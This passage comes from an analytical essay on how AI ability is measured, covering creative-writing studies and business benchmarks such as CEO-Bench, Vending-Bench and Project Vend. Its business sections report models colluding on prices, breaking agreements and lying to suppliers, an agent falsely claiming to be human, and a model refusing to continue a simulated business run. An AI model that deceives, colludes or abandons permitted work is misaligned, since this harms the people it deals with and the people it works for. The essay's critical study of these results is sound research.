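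A full list of the problems would be better still, since other people could then judge the difficulty for themselves. For anyone to compute a meaningful rate, a report of AI discoveries needs to include:

1. every problem tried, how the company chose it, and whether it did so before seeing any results
2. the number of attempts at each problem, the prompts and human help, and whether later attempts could see earlier ones
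3. the time and money spent on failures as well as on successes
4. the rule for counting a success, including how it treats special cases, known results and conjectures refuted only as worded
5. who or what checked each answer, and how many answers failed the check
6. any solutions that the company found but did not publish.

FrontierMath Erdős meets much of this by design, because Epoch fixed the problems, their formal statements and the budget in advance.

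## Who decides whether a machine writes well?

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can establish that a short story is good. Researchers who want to know how well AI writes have to ask readers, who often disagree.

### Turning opinions into a score

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way of handling this called the consensual assessment technique. She defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. A researcher finds judges who know the field, gives them no definition of creativity and asks them to rate a set of works without consulting one another. Each judge sees the works in a different random order and compares them with each other rather than with an ideal. The judges also rate qualities such as technical skill, so the researcher can check whether they are using "creative" to mean "well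 made". If their ratings agree closely enough, the researcher averages them.

Because the ratings are relative, an average of six out of seven means only that a story did well in its batch. The same story might average four in a stronger batch, so these scores can't show whether AI is improving from year to year unless researchers include some of the old stories in each new batch.

A rubric lists the qualities judges should look for and how much each one counts. This makes their reasons easier to inspect, but the weights can decide the result. Suppose one story scores 9 for clarity and 5 for originality, and another scores 5 and 9. They tie if the two qualities count equally, but the first wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if clarity counts for 60% of the mark.

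In a blind pairwise comparison, judges read two texts without knowing who or what wrote them and choose the better one. Choosing is easier than giving marks, but it doesn't show how much better the chosen text is, so a text that is only slightly better than the others could win every comparison.

With any of these methods, agreement between judges is evidence that they are responding to something in the texts rather than guessing, but it doesn't show that they are responding to literary quality. Judges who learned the same rules at the same schools would tend to agree even if the rules were bad.

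### Fifty authors in 450 words

The most detailed blind comparison so far appears in two papers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used 28 expert judges and 131 general readers. The latest version of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 516 general readers and apparently the same expert judgements.

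Five doctoral students in English helped choose 50 authors with distinctive styles, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway and the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. For each author they prepared 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of one other passage. The task was to write that passage in the author's style, in at most 450 words.

The 28 experts also wrote the human entries. All but one had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing (an MFA), mostly at leading American programmes. Three of them wrote a version for each author, with no time limit and for $75 apiece. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024, received the same instructions.

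The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by training it further on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one and trained the model to turn each summary back into the original passage. They excluded the passages that the contestants had to imitate from the training.

The judges then compared human and AI versions of the same passage. They chose which version was better written and, in a separate task with the original in front of them, which was closer to the author's style. No expert judged their own work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon settled each pair by a majority vote of three experts and, separately, of five general readers. The table shows how often the AI text won.

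| AI text and question | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, writing quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted only, style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the AI worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI writing in 62.2% after fine-tuning. According to the paper's abstract, general readers consistently preferred AI, which slightly overstates the result for the prompted texts. General readers preferred the style of the human version in 56% of 150 pairs, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it.

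The larger sample settles the question of quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 individual judgements, with three experts and about 20 general readers for every pair. They report them as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The experts' ratio for the style of the fine-tuned texts was 8.16, but they did not choose the AI text eight times as often. They chose it 74% of the time, so the odds were about 2.9 to 1 for the AI text and 1 to 2.9 for the human one, and the first figure divided by the second is about 8. To convert such a ratio r back into the AI's share of the votes, we can use

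share = √r / (1 + √r)

For the quality of the prompted texts, the experts' ratio of 0.13 corresponds to 27% of votes for AI, and the general readers' ratio of 1.82 corresponds to 57%. AI won only 17% of pairs among the experts, less than its 27% of votes, because a majority vote counts every two-to-one split as a win and ignores the dissenting vote.

After fine-tuning, the AI text received 58% of the experts' votes on quality and 70% of the general readers'. The margin of error puts the experts' figure between about 52% and 63%, so their preference was real but modest. That figure comes from only 30 AI texts, since the researchers paired each one with three human versions.

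### What the judges agreed on

Experts agreed moderately well about quality, with a kappa of 0.41 for the prompted texts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. The 516 general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08 and 0.12). Their low agreement does not mean their preference for AI was noise, because kappa here measures whether readers agree about which pairs are exceptions to the overall preference. If every reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI text in every pair, AI would win comfortably and kappa would still be zero.

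The experts often gave the same reasons too. Two of them marked down the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two picked out the same image of a blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed. They probably weren't choosing at random, then, but some of the agreement may come from their training. One of the writers told the researchers that AI's homogenising voice was no different from "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs".

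General readers mostly rewarded writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for very long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and how a passage achieved its effect. But one expert admitted afterwards to having looked mainly for readability, perhaps at the expense of something more unusual.

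### How the mix of judges changes the winner

The two groups disagreed about the prompted texts, so a researcher who combined their votes could get either result. The table shows results for panels with different mixes of the two groups, calculated from each group's voting rates on writing quality.

| Panel | AI's share, prompted | AI's share, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 27% | 58% |
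| Equal numbers | 42% | 64% |
| 3 experts, 5 general readers | 46% | 65% |
| 3 experts, 19 general readers | 53% | 68% |
| General readers only | 57% | 70% |

The prompted AI wins if experts cast less than about a quarter of the votes and loses otherwise. The third and fourth rows show the panels that the two papers used for these texts. If the researchers had pooled each panel's votes, one paper would have reported a human win and the other an AI win on the same passages.

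Chakrabarty and colleagues separate experts from general readers in their main results but pool them when comparing authors. They report that the fine-tuned AI did better than people on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors. Seven-eighths of the pooled votes came from general readers, so the figure is weak evidence of what experts thought of any one author.

A publisher who wants to know what book buyers would enjoy has good reason to ask general readers, and the editor of a literary magazine has good reason to ask experts. Neither group is wrong about its own preferences, but a researcher who says that AI writes better or worse than people has chosen between them, perhaps without noticing. The fine-tuned result depends less on this choice, because AI wins with any mix of general readers and experts.

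### Is imitation a test of literary ability?

The prompt told the contestants what happened in the passage, who was in it and how the author wrote, so they had little to invent beyond the wording. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that so short a text may not show plot, character development and structure, but argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work, and that writers have always learned by imitation.

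That seems a fair defence of the task as a test of prose. A system that couldn't write 450 good words in Han Kang's style would be unlikely to write a whole novel in it. But success doesn't show that the system could write the novel, still less that it could have invented the style. Readers admire Hemingway in large part because nobody had written quite like him before.

The human side of the comparison was also weak. The writers were imitating another author's voice, and one said they had partly treated the task as paid labour. They had 20 sample passages and whatever they remembered of the author's work, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on all of the author's books. The researchers could not include the original passages in the comparison because judges might have read them or looked them up. The result therefore shows that AI can imitate Marilynne Robinson better than a talented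 graduate student can, but not that it can write as well as Robinson herself.

### Complete stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories instead, in a study The Guardian reported in August 2026. According to TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*, they took three stories from a respected literary magazine or collection and had ChatGPT write three to match. Each participant read one story, which was labeled, correctly or incorrectly, as written by a person or by AI.

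Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'* (2026) reports that 1,682 readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human ones. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes earlier experiments that found AI weaker than people at writing engaging stories. Better models may explain the reversal, but the stories and readers also differed.

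A sample of 1,682 readers gives a precise estimate of how much people like these six stories, but a much less precise estimate of how much they like AI fiction in general, because only three of the stories were written by AI. One unusually dull human story could account for much of a 6% difference. The researchers would need more stories, rather than more readers, to reduce that risk.

They also gave new groups of readers one story of each kind and asked which was which. In the first group, 39.93% of 424 people answered correctly, and in the second, 51.97% of 481 did. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) concludes that readers can't tell the difference, which fits the second group's result but not the first's. In a group of 424, 40% is too far below half to be chance, so many of those readers must have noticed a difference between the stories and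 drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* suggests how this could happen. Its participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, but they tended to assume the more readable text was human. Weisberg likewise thinks the AI stories were clearer and more direct, and that they usually stated their main message instead of leaving readers to infer it. Readers who knew AI systems well did better at identifying the stories, while those who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature did not.

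Readers also enjoyed the AI stories more in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), where 67% of preferences went to the AI story. The study compared four groups of readers who understood the word "kitsch" differently. When readers who took it to mean bad art judged the AI story the kitschier of the two, only 28.6% preferred it. Among readers who associated kitsch with fluency, the figure was 80%. Kitsch ratings alone would not have shown whether readers liked a story, because some used the word as criticism and others as something close to praise.

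The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test in 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words, four of them by novelists who had together sold around 15 million books. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories. Lawrence (2025) thought that human writers would have won every time with novellas, and that readers who like books tend to give very short stories low ratings whoever writes them.

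There is little evidence about longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels and preferred the human ones, although they struggled to identify which were which. Weaknesses that don't matter on one page may add up over 30 pages. But the study had only 15 readers, and it tested translation, where a novelist has already supplied the plot and characters.

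For whole books, the evidence is mainly sales data. Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others. Sales are an imperfect measure of quality, and authors who leave obvious signs of AI in a book may also have taken less care with everything else.

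### Originality and sameness

Suppose an AI system writes the same very good story about a lighthouse keeper, with new names, whenever anyone asks for fiction. It would win most of its pairwise comparisons. A judge who read only one pair would have no reason to object, because the repetition is visible only to someone who reads several of the system's stories.

According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because Its Stupid and Bad*, a study called StoryScope found that narrators in AI stories explicitly explain the theme 77% of the time. The Villanova readers may have liked this habit because it makes a story easier to follow, while the experts objected to over-explanation in the Ernaux imitation. Readers who met it in every story might come to agree with the experts.

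Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, shows the same thing about people writing with AI help. Generative AI made individual stories more creative but made the stories less varied as a group. A writer deciding whether to use AI would notice the improvement, while an editor reading all the stories would notice how similar they were.

In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank endings to Japanese stories separately for quality and originality. This is better than asking only which text is best, but judges can assess originality only against what they have read, which probably doesn't include the system's previous endings. A proper test would give the same brief to one system 100 times and to 100 people once each, then measure how similar the texts in each set are. Chakrabarty and colleagues used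 only one passage from each fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from their study whether a second would have been much the same.

### The same text with a different label

Blind comparisons hide who wrote each text, which readers normally know. Researchers test how much this matters by giving people identical texts and changing only the name of the supposed author.

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. Then they asked 556 people and 13 AI models which text better matched the named style. Some saw the texts without authorship labels, some with correct labels and some with the labels swapped. The table shows how often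 each group chose GPT-4's text.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points. The effect sizes are 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the models on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between two percentages on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

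These figures compare two extremes, because swapping the labels helps one text and harms the other. The middle column shows the results for readers who saw correct labels. GPT-4's text did 7.5 points worse with people under correct labels than with no labels, enough to turn a small but clear lead into an even split. The labels also named Queneau, so part of the effect may come from respect for a famous writer. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings to check for this sort of problem, but only on the AI judges.

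Most other experiments also find a bias against writing that readers believe involved AI. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes studies in which people found identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped to write it. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that the bias seems very hard to overcome. In the Villanova study, labeling a story as human-written raised its rating by about 3%. The AI stories led by 6% for quality, so they would probably have stayed slightly ahead if all the stories had been labeled correctly.

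*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered study, found no reliable effect of authorship labels on readers' ratings of stories. Stories with a human label averaged 4.72, those with an AI label 4.52, and those with no label 4.37. The gap between the first two is about 0.14 standard deviations. The study had roughly 250 readers in three groups, and a researcher would need about 800 in each group to detect such a small gap reliably. The result is therefore compatible with a small penalty for the AI label as well as with none.

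Ratings may also exaggerate how much readers care whether AI wrote a text. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown, and told only some of them that AI had written it. Readers rated the story lower when they thought it was by AI. But in an article reposted by WordDisk, the researchers report that most people put in the same time and money to read it, whatever they had been told. Readers give up nothing by rating a story low, so their ratings may partly record what they think they ought to prefer.

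### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many developers have AI models mark creative writing instead. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the models divided their choices almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4 when the texts had no labels. This doesn't show that the models judge as people do, even though it looks impartial, because two judges can each choose the AI text half the time and disagree about every pair.

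The models' response to labels is more worrying. In a second experiment, 14 models judged stories by all 14, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points on average, whichever model had written the story. The judges could count the same feature for or against a text depending on its label. A model's written explanation of its verdict is therefore weak evidence of what determined it.

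Anyone who uses an AI judge should at least remove the authors' names, and could also swap them to measure how much the verdicts change. They should also check the AI judge's marks against people's marks. The earlier results show that the choice of people matters, because a model that agreed closely with general readers would often contradict the experts.

### What blind judging misses

Removing the names from texts doesn't always conceal whether a person or an AI wrote them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97% of the prompted texts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, the experts liked a passage less when Pangram rated it more likely to be AI-written.

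The experts may have disliked the clichés and other habits that gave the AI away. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect. Or they may have recognised the AI and marked it down for that reason. One said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person". To the extent that this happened, 82.7% overstates how much better the human prose was. General readers didn't penalise texts that Pangram could detect, either because they didn't recognise them or because they didn't mind.

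A different problem arises when a text's value depends partly on who wrote it. Il Foglio concludes from the Villanova study that the idea of a story being worth more because of the life behind it is an aesthetic prejudice. This is at least arguable for a short story about invented people, but much less convincing for a memoir, whose author claims that the events happened. One passage in the fifty-author study imitated Cheryl Strayed and was about a mother's death. Strayed's memoir *Wild* describes the death of her own mother, and readers respond partly to the fact that it happened. Neither an AI model nor a student imitating Strayed is reporting a personal loss, so the comparison left out this part of the memoir's value.

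Whether to hide the author therefore depends on the claim being tested. Blind judging is right for testing whether a system can produce prose that readers enjoy, because with a label the test would also measure their attitude to AI. But readers need to know what they are reading if the claim is that they would value AI books as they value human ones. Running both versions of the test, as Haverals and Martin did, answers both questions and shows how much the results differ.

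### Competitions

A literary competition has some advantages over an experiment, because the entrants write what they like, at greater length, and the judges have reputations to protect. In 2024 the University of California, Santa Barbara held one that accepted work by people, by AI and by the two together. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes it from the head judge's point of view and examines the judges' expectations and biases.

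Entries that mix human and machine work make a writing contest realistic but hard to interpret. If a person asks for 50 stories, submits the best one and improves its ending, a win shows what that person and the system can do together, but not what the system would produce for someone who asked once. As with mathematical problems, we would need to know how many attempts the entrant threw away, and an entrant has little reason to keep count.

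The problem is worse when nobody knows which entries used AI. In 2026 online readers accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detection program's results supported the accusations, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The prize's publisher ran its own check, which was inconclusive. The Indian Express' *What AI doesn’t tell you* reports that the magazine Granta eventually withheld publication after an accusation against one of the regional winners.

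If AI did write any of those stories, the prize was a better test than most experiments, since the judges chose complete works from a large field and didn't know they were testing a machine. But nobody has established who wrote the stories, so the result isn't evidence for or against AI's writing ability. To measure that ability, a competition's organizers would have to record how each entry was made and keep that information from the judges until they had chosen.

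## Can running a company measure an AI's ability?

Profit seems to avoid the disagreements that make fiction hard to score, because it takes no judgment to tell whether an AI system that runs a business for a year ends with more money than it had at the start. But profit depends on how much money the system began with, how much people helped it, and luck, as well as on its ability.

### CEO-Bench

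In June 2026 three Princeton researchers released a simulated test of business management. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an AI agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash on the last day. If the balance ever falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

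Each week the agent can use 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising, fund research or negotiate with large customers. It also writes its own programs to analyse a database of 19 tables, including data on orders, subscriptions and support tickets. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations and complaints.

The customers follow fixed rules. They subscribe only if the product seems good enough for its price, and competitors keep raising the standard. The company pays for advertising and research immediately, but the resulting revenue may take weeks to arrive. The agent therefore has to invest enough to grow without spending so much that it goes bankrupt.

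Each model had three runs, and the ranking uses the best one. The first abstract of *CEO-Bench* (2026), published on 16 June, lists only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as finishing with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 then took first place, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The Princeton team has since revised the figures and added newer models.

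| | Best run, June | Best run, revised | Bankruptcies, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |

The baseline is a simple program that doesn't use a language model. In June three models beat it, but in the revised results none of the 16 did, and 13 never finished a run above $1 million. The baseline's balance didn't change, which suggests that the simulated economy stayed the same. The software around the models may have changed, or the new runs may have gone differently by chance.

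In the June result for Fable 5, one of the three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 refused them. The $47.15 million was therefore partly Opus 4.8's work, and it is unclear how much Fable 5 would have made alone. Refusals matter to a business that wants to use the model, but they aren't evidence of poor commercial judgement.

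The baseline also had some help. It charges fixed prices, advertises to one group of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. The researchers tried 24 versions in the same simulated market they used for scoring and kept the best. They also had it advertise in the channel that the simulator's settings made most effective, whereas the models had to find that channel from sales data. The comparison shows that the models missed a simple strategy that would have worked well, but not that a simple program given the same information would have found it.

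The score is the company's cash on the last day, which is also an incomplete measure of what the company is worth. In its best revised run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420, while Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week. A buyer would normally pay more for a company with loyal customers.

The length of the test matters as well. Fable 5's best revised run was down to about $626,000 after 30 days because it had spent heavily on growth. If the test had ended then, the run would have looked like a failure. If it had started with $300,000 and followed the same plan, it would have gone bankrupt within the month.

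Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that a company could finish with $2.2 billion, so the benchmark seems far from saturated. They assume that the company wins and keeps all 26 groups of customers, then halve the result to allow for practical difficulties. Nobody has shown that any strategy could reach this figure. But even if it is 100 times too high, Fable 5's revised score is little more than half of the remaining $22 million.

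### How little three runs show

GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs. If we count those two runs as zero, its average is $3.8 million, a third of its score in the ranking. The standard error is also $3.8 million, so luck alone could easily have doubled the average or brought it close to zero.

Suppose one model has a one in five chance of finishing with $12 million and otherwise goes bankrupt, so it averages $2.4 million over many runs. A second model always finishes with $3 million. The first model succeeds at least once in three runs 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so a ranking by best run would put it first almost half the time, although it does worse on average and usually loses everything. Averaging the three runs doesn't help, because a single success gives the first model an average of $4 million, which is still more than the second model's $3 million.

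More runs help only if the researchers stop ranking by the best run. With 30 runs each, the gambler would come first about 24% of the time in a ranking by average, but more than 99% of the time in a ranking by best run.

Bankruptcy counts from three runs are also unreliable. If two models each have an even chance of going bankrupt in any run, their counts after three runs each will differ about 69% of the time. The difference between one bankruptcy for Fable 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore almost no evidence that one model is more prone to bankruptcy. Researchers would need nearly 100 runs to estimate one model's bankruptcy rate to within ten percentage points. Fable 5's best revised run cost $265 in model fees, so 100 similar runs would cost about $26,500, which helps explain why the researchers stopped at three.

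All the runs also used the same seed, the number that determines a simulator's random events, so the models were never tested under different random events. *CEO Arena* (2026) improves on this by having AI-run companies compete with one another for 500 days under three seeds, with 24 results for each agent. Its rule-based competitor came from a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, which avoids tuning that competitor to the test. The 24 results aren't independent, because they share three seeds and mostly the same rivals, but they are much better evidence than three runs in one market.

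*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, with three seeds per model. Only three models consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. A 5% gap over three runs is a weak reason to prefer Opus 4.6, especially as GLM-5 cost one-eleventh as much to run.

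### What the other tests cover

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 tests an agent on a much narrower business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The score is an average over five runs. Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700, but the designers estimate that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

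In Vending-Bench 2, an agent can make steady money by restocking once it has found decent suppliers and products that sell. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent can keep doing a fairly simple job sensibly for a long time. That is useful to know, but it covers only a small part of building a company. CEO-Bench requires larger investments that pay off later.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), by Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, puts more weight on bargaining. Six AI-run farmers, roasters and retailers trade for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and the same background model always runs the other five firms. The best models sold at higher prices, and the top one also bought its supplies much more cheaply. These prices partly reflect how readily the background model makes concessions, so a model that scores well might not negotiate as well with people.

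*StartupBench*, from August 2026, tests whether AI models can do the work that AI startups' products do, rather than whether they can run a startup. Its tasks are based on products that people had demonstrably adopted, and each has a detailed marking scheme. The best model completed only about 30% of the tasks, although it made substantial progress on many others.

That gap could arise without any serious weakness, because small failure rates add up, as they would for the 20 papers in Marcus and Brundage's bet. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 89% of the time would meet all ten only 31% of the time. A customer who needs the finished work would still be right to care about the 31%. But StartupBench measures whether an AI can do the work a startup sells, not whether it can run the startup. A founder who can't do the work may hire someone who can, and an agent that does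 it perfectly may still go bankrupt by charging too little.

| Test | What the AI does | Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Runs a software company, including prices, advertising, research and sales | Final cash | Inventing a product, raising money, legal compliance, security |
| YC-Bench | Chooses contracts and manages staff for a startup | Final funds | Developing a product of its own |
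| Vending-Bench 2 | Stocks and prices a vending machine | Average final balance | Choosing the type of business, developing a product |
| CoffeeBench | Runs a coffee roaster that trades with other AI-run firms | Net income | Selling to people, starting a new type of business |
| StartupBench | Completes tasks for which people already use AI products | Share of tasks completed | Finding customers, setting prices, managing cash |

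### Profit from broken promises

In a competitive version of Vending-Bench in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another. They discussed fixing prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either rival, and lied to suppliers.

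Real businesses sometimes profit from lying, so a simulation can reasonably allow it. But a real company that fixes prices risks prosecution, and suppliers it cheats can sue or refuse to deal with it again. A simulation that leaves out these consequences makes dishonesty look like better management than it is. Its designers could add penalties, but they would have to guess how often cheats get caught. It would be simpler to report broken agreements next to the profit and let readers decide how much weight to give them.

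### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs also puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. In Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

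The second phase went better. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that this phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Changing them all at once was sensible if the aim was to run a better shop, but it made the phase a poor test of the new model, because the old model might have done just as well with the new tools.

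By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents made all the business decisions, and that people could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Charging for human help is a good idea because it puts the cost into the accounts. It works less well for advice, because one timely suggestion may be worth far more than the minutes it took.

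The company then opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by Luna, an agent that uses Claude. Luna got $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, designed the shop and hired staff, but people signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

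Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Luna, the AI running it, made some obvious mistakes, such as approving every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things, so the loss might have been larger with less attentive staff.

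Some of the loss may have had little to do with Luna. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months, which is nearly half the loss if it came out of Luna's budget. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, and its founders said they didn't expect the business to be lucrative. A capable human manager might have lost money there too. Without a similar shop run by a person, we can't tell how much worse Luna did than a person would have.

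Customers may also behave differently because they know an AI is in charge. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, which few people would attempt with an ordinary shopkeeper. But publicity also attracts curious customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm, when novelty would have helped most. Publicity hadn't kept Andon Market busy by September, when a visiting reporter found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

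### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, comes closer to building a company from nothing. Its name recalls Suleyman's $1 million test, and in it AI models invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money.

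GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs' figures for individual businesses also show that one with sales could lose more than one without. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18. An agent that kept its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every model in the test.

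Ranking by profit makes sense over a period long enough for spending to pay off, but after 77 hours the ranking mostly reflects who spent least. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 lost money early on, before making its largest gains. These businesses might have recovered too, though a loss of $503 after two sales isn't promising.

The 15 failures also don't show that AI is worse than people at running a company. If each new business had a 10% chance of making a profit, all 15 would lose money about 21% of the time. Andon Labs could make the result more informative by giving human founders the same $1,000, rules and deadline.

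### What Polsia's revenue measures

Some companies say they already run businesses with AI. One of the best known is Polsia, whose founder, Ben Cera, has no employees. In March 2026, Polsia reported 1,682 companies on its platform and annual recurring revenue of $1.6 million. A reader might conclude from these figures that AI agents had built 1,682 companies that together earned $1.6 million a year from their customers.

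Most of Polsia's $1,411,332 in revenue came from the people who had signed up to have companies built. Warner (2026), who interviewed Cera, explains that these founders paid Polsia $50 a month, plus extra for advertising and additional work. Sales to the companies' own customers were "tiny". If all 1,682 companies paid the basic fee, it would bring in about $1 million a year.

People also made some of the most important decisions. They supplied the idea for each business, made some key choices later and decided whether to pay for advertisements. The agents built the websites, sent sales emails, made videos and answered customers. Cera told Warner that the system needs someone with taste and knowledge of the field. Although Polsia's revenue is good evidence of demand for this service, it is rather poor evidence that an AI can build a company that anyone wants to buy from.

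Polsia also takes 20% of what the companies earn, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*. If Polsia published its income from that share, readers could work out the companies' total sales, since $10,000 in commission would mean $50,000 in sales. Cera has conceded that the best of roughly 8,800 businesses had made about $4,000.

The headline figures can also mislead because a run rate projects a recent period's revenue over a year. Polsia later reported a run rate of $10 million, but Cera told Warner that about half of the customers left in their first month and that some of the revenue, such as payments for domain names, didn't recur. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $50 a month. The run rate after the first month is $600,000. If half of them leave before the second payment and nobody else joins or leaves, the company takes in $325,000 over the year.

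Even the $1,411,332 is probably an annual rate, although Warner calls it revenue Polsia had earned. The company was only a few months old and its annual rate had just reached $1.6 million, so it could hardly have earned $1.4 million by then.

Critics say few of the companies earn much. Cera replies that fewer than 10% of Shopify stores are profitable and that Polsia's companies need more time. This is a fair defence of the founders' chances, but it also means that a handful of successes would prove little. If one business in 1,000 did well by luck, regardless of who ran it, 8,800 businesses would produce about nine successes. Journalists could profile all nine accurately and still mislead readers about what the agents can do.

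One-person companies that use AI are a different case. Fortune (2026) describes a founder named Snyder, who had no technical background and used AI coding tools to build a consulting platform for small charities in six months. Snyder made the decisions, so the company's success shows what a person can do with AI. The same article cites census figures of 29.8 million American businesses without employees and $1.7 trillion in combined revenue. That averages about $57,000 per business, but the figures don't show how many of these businesses use AI or how many an AI runs.

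### Simulation or market?

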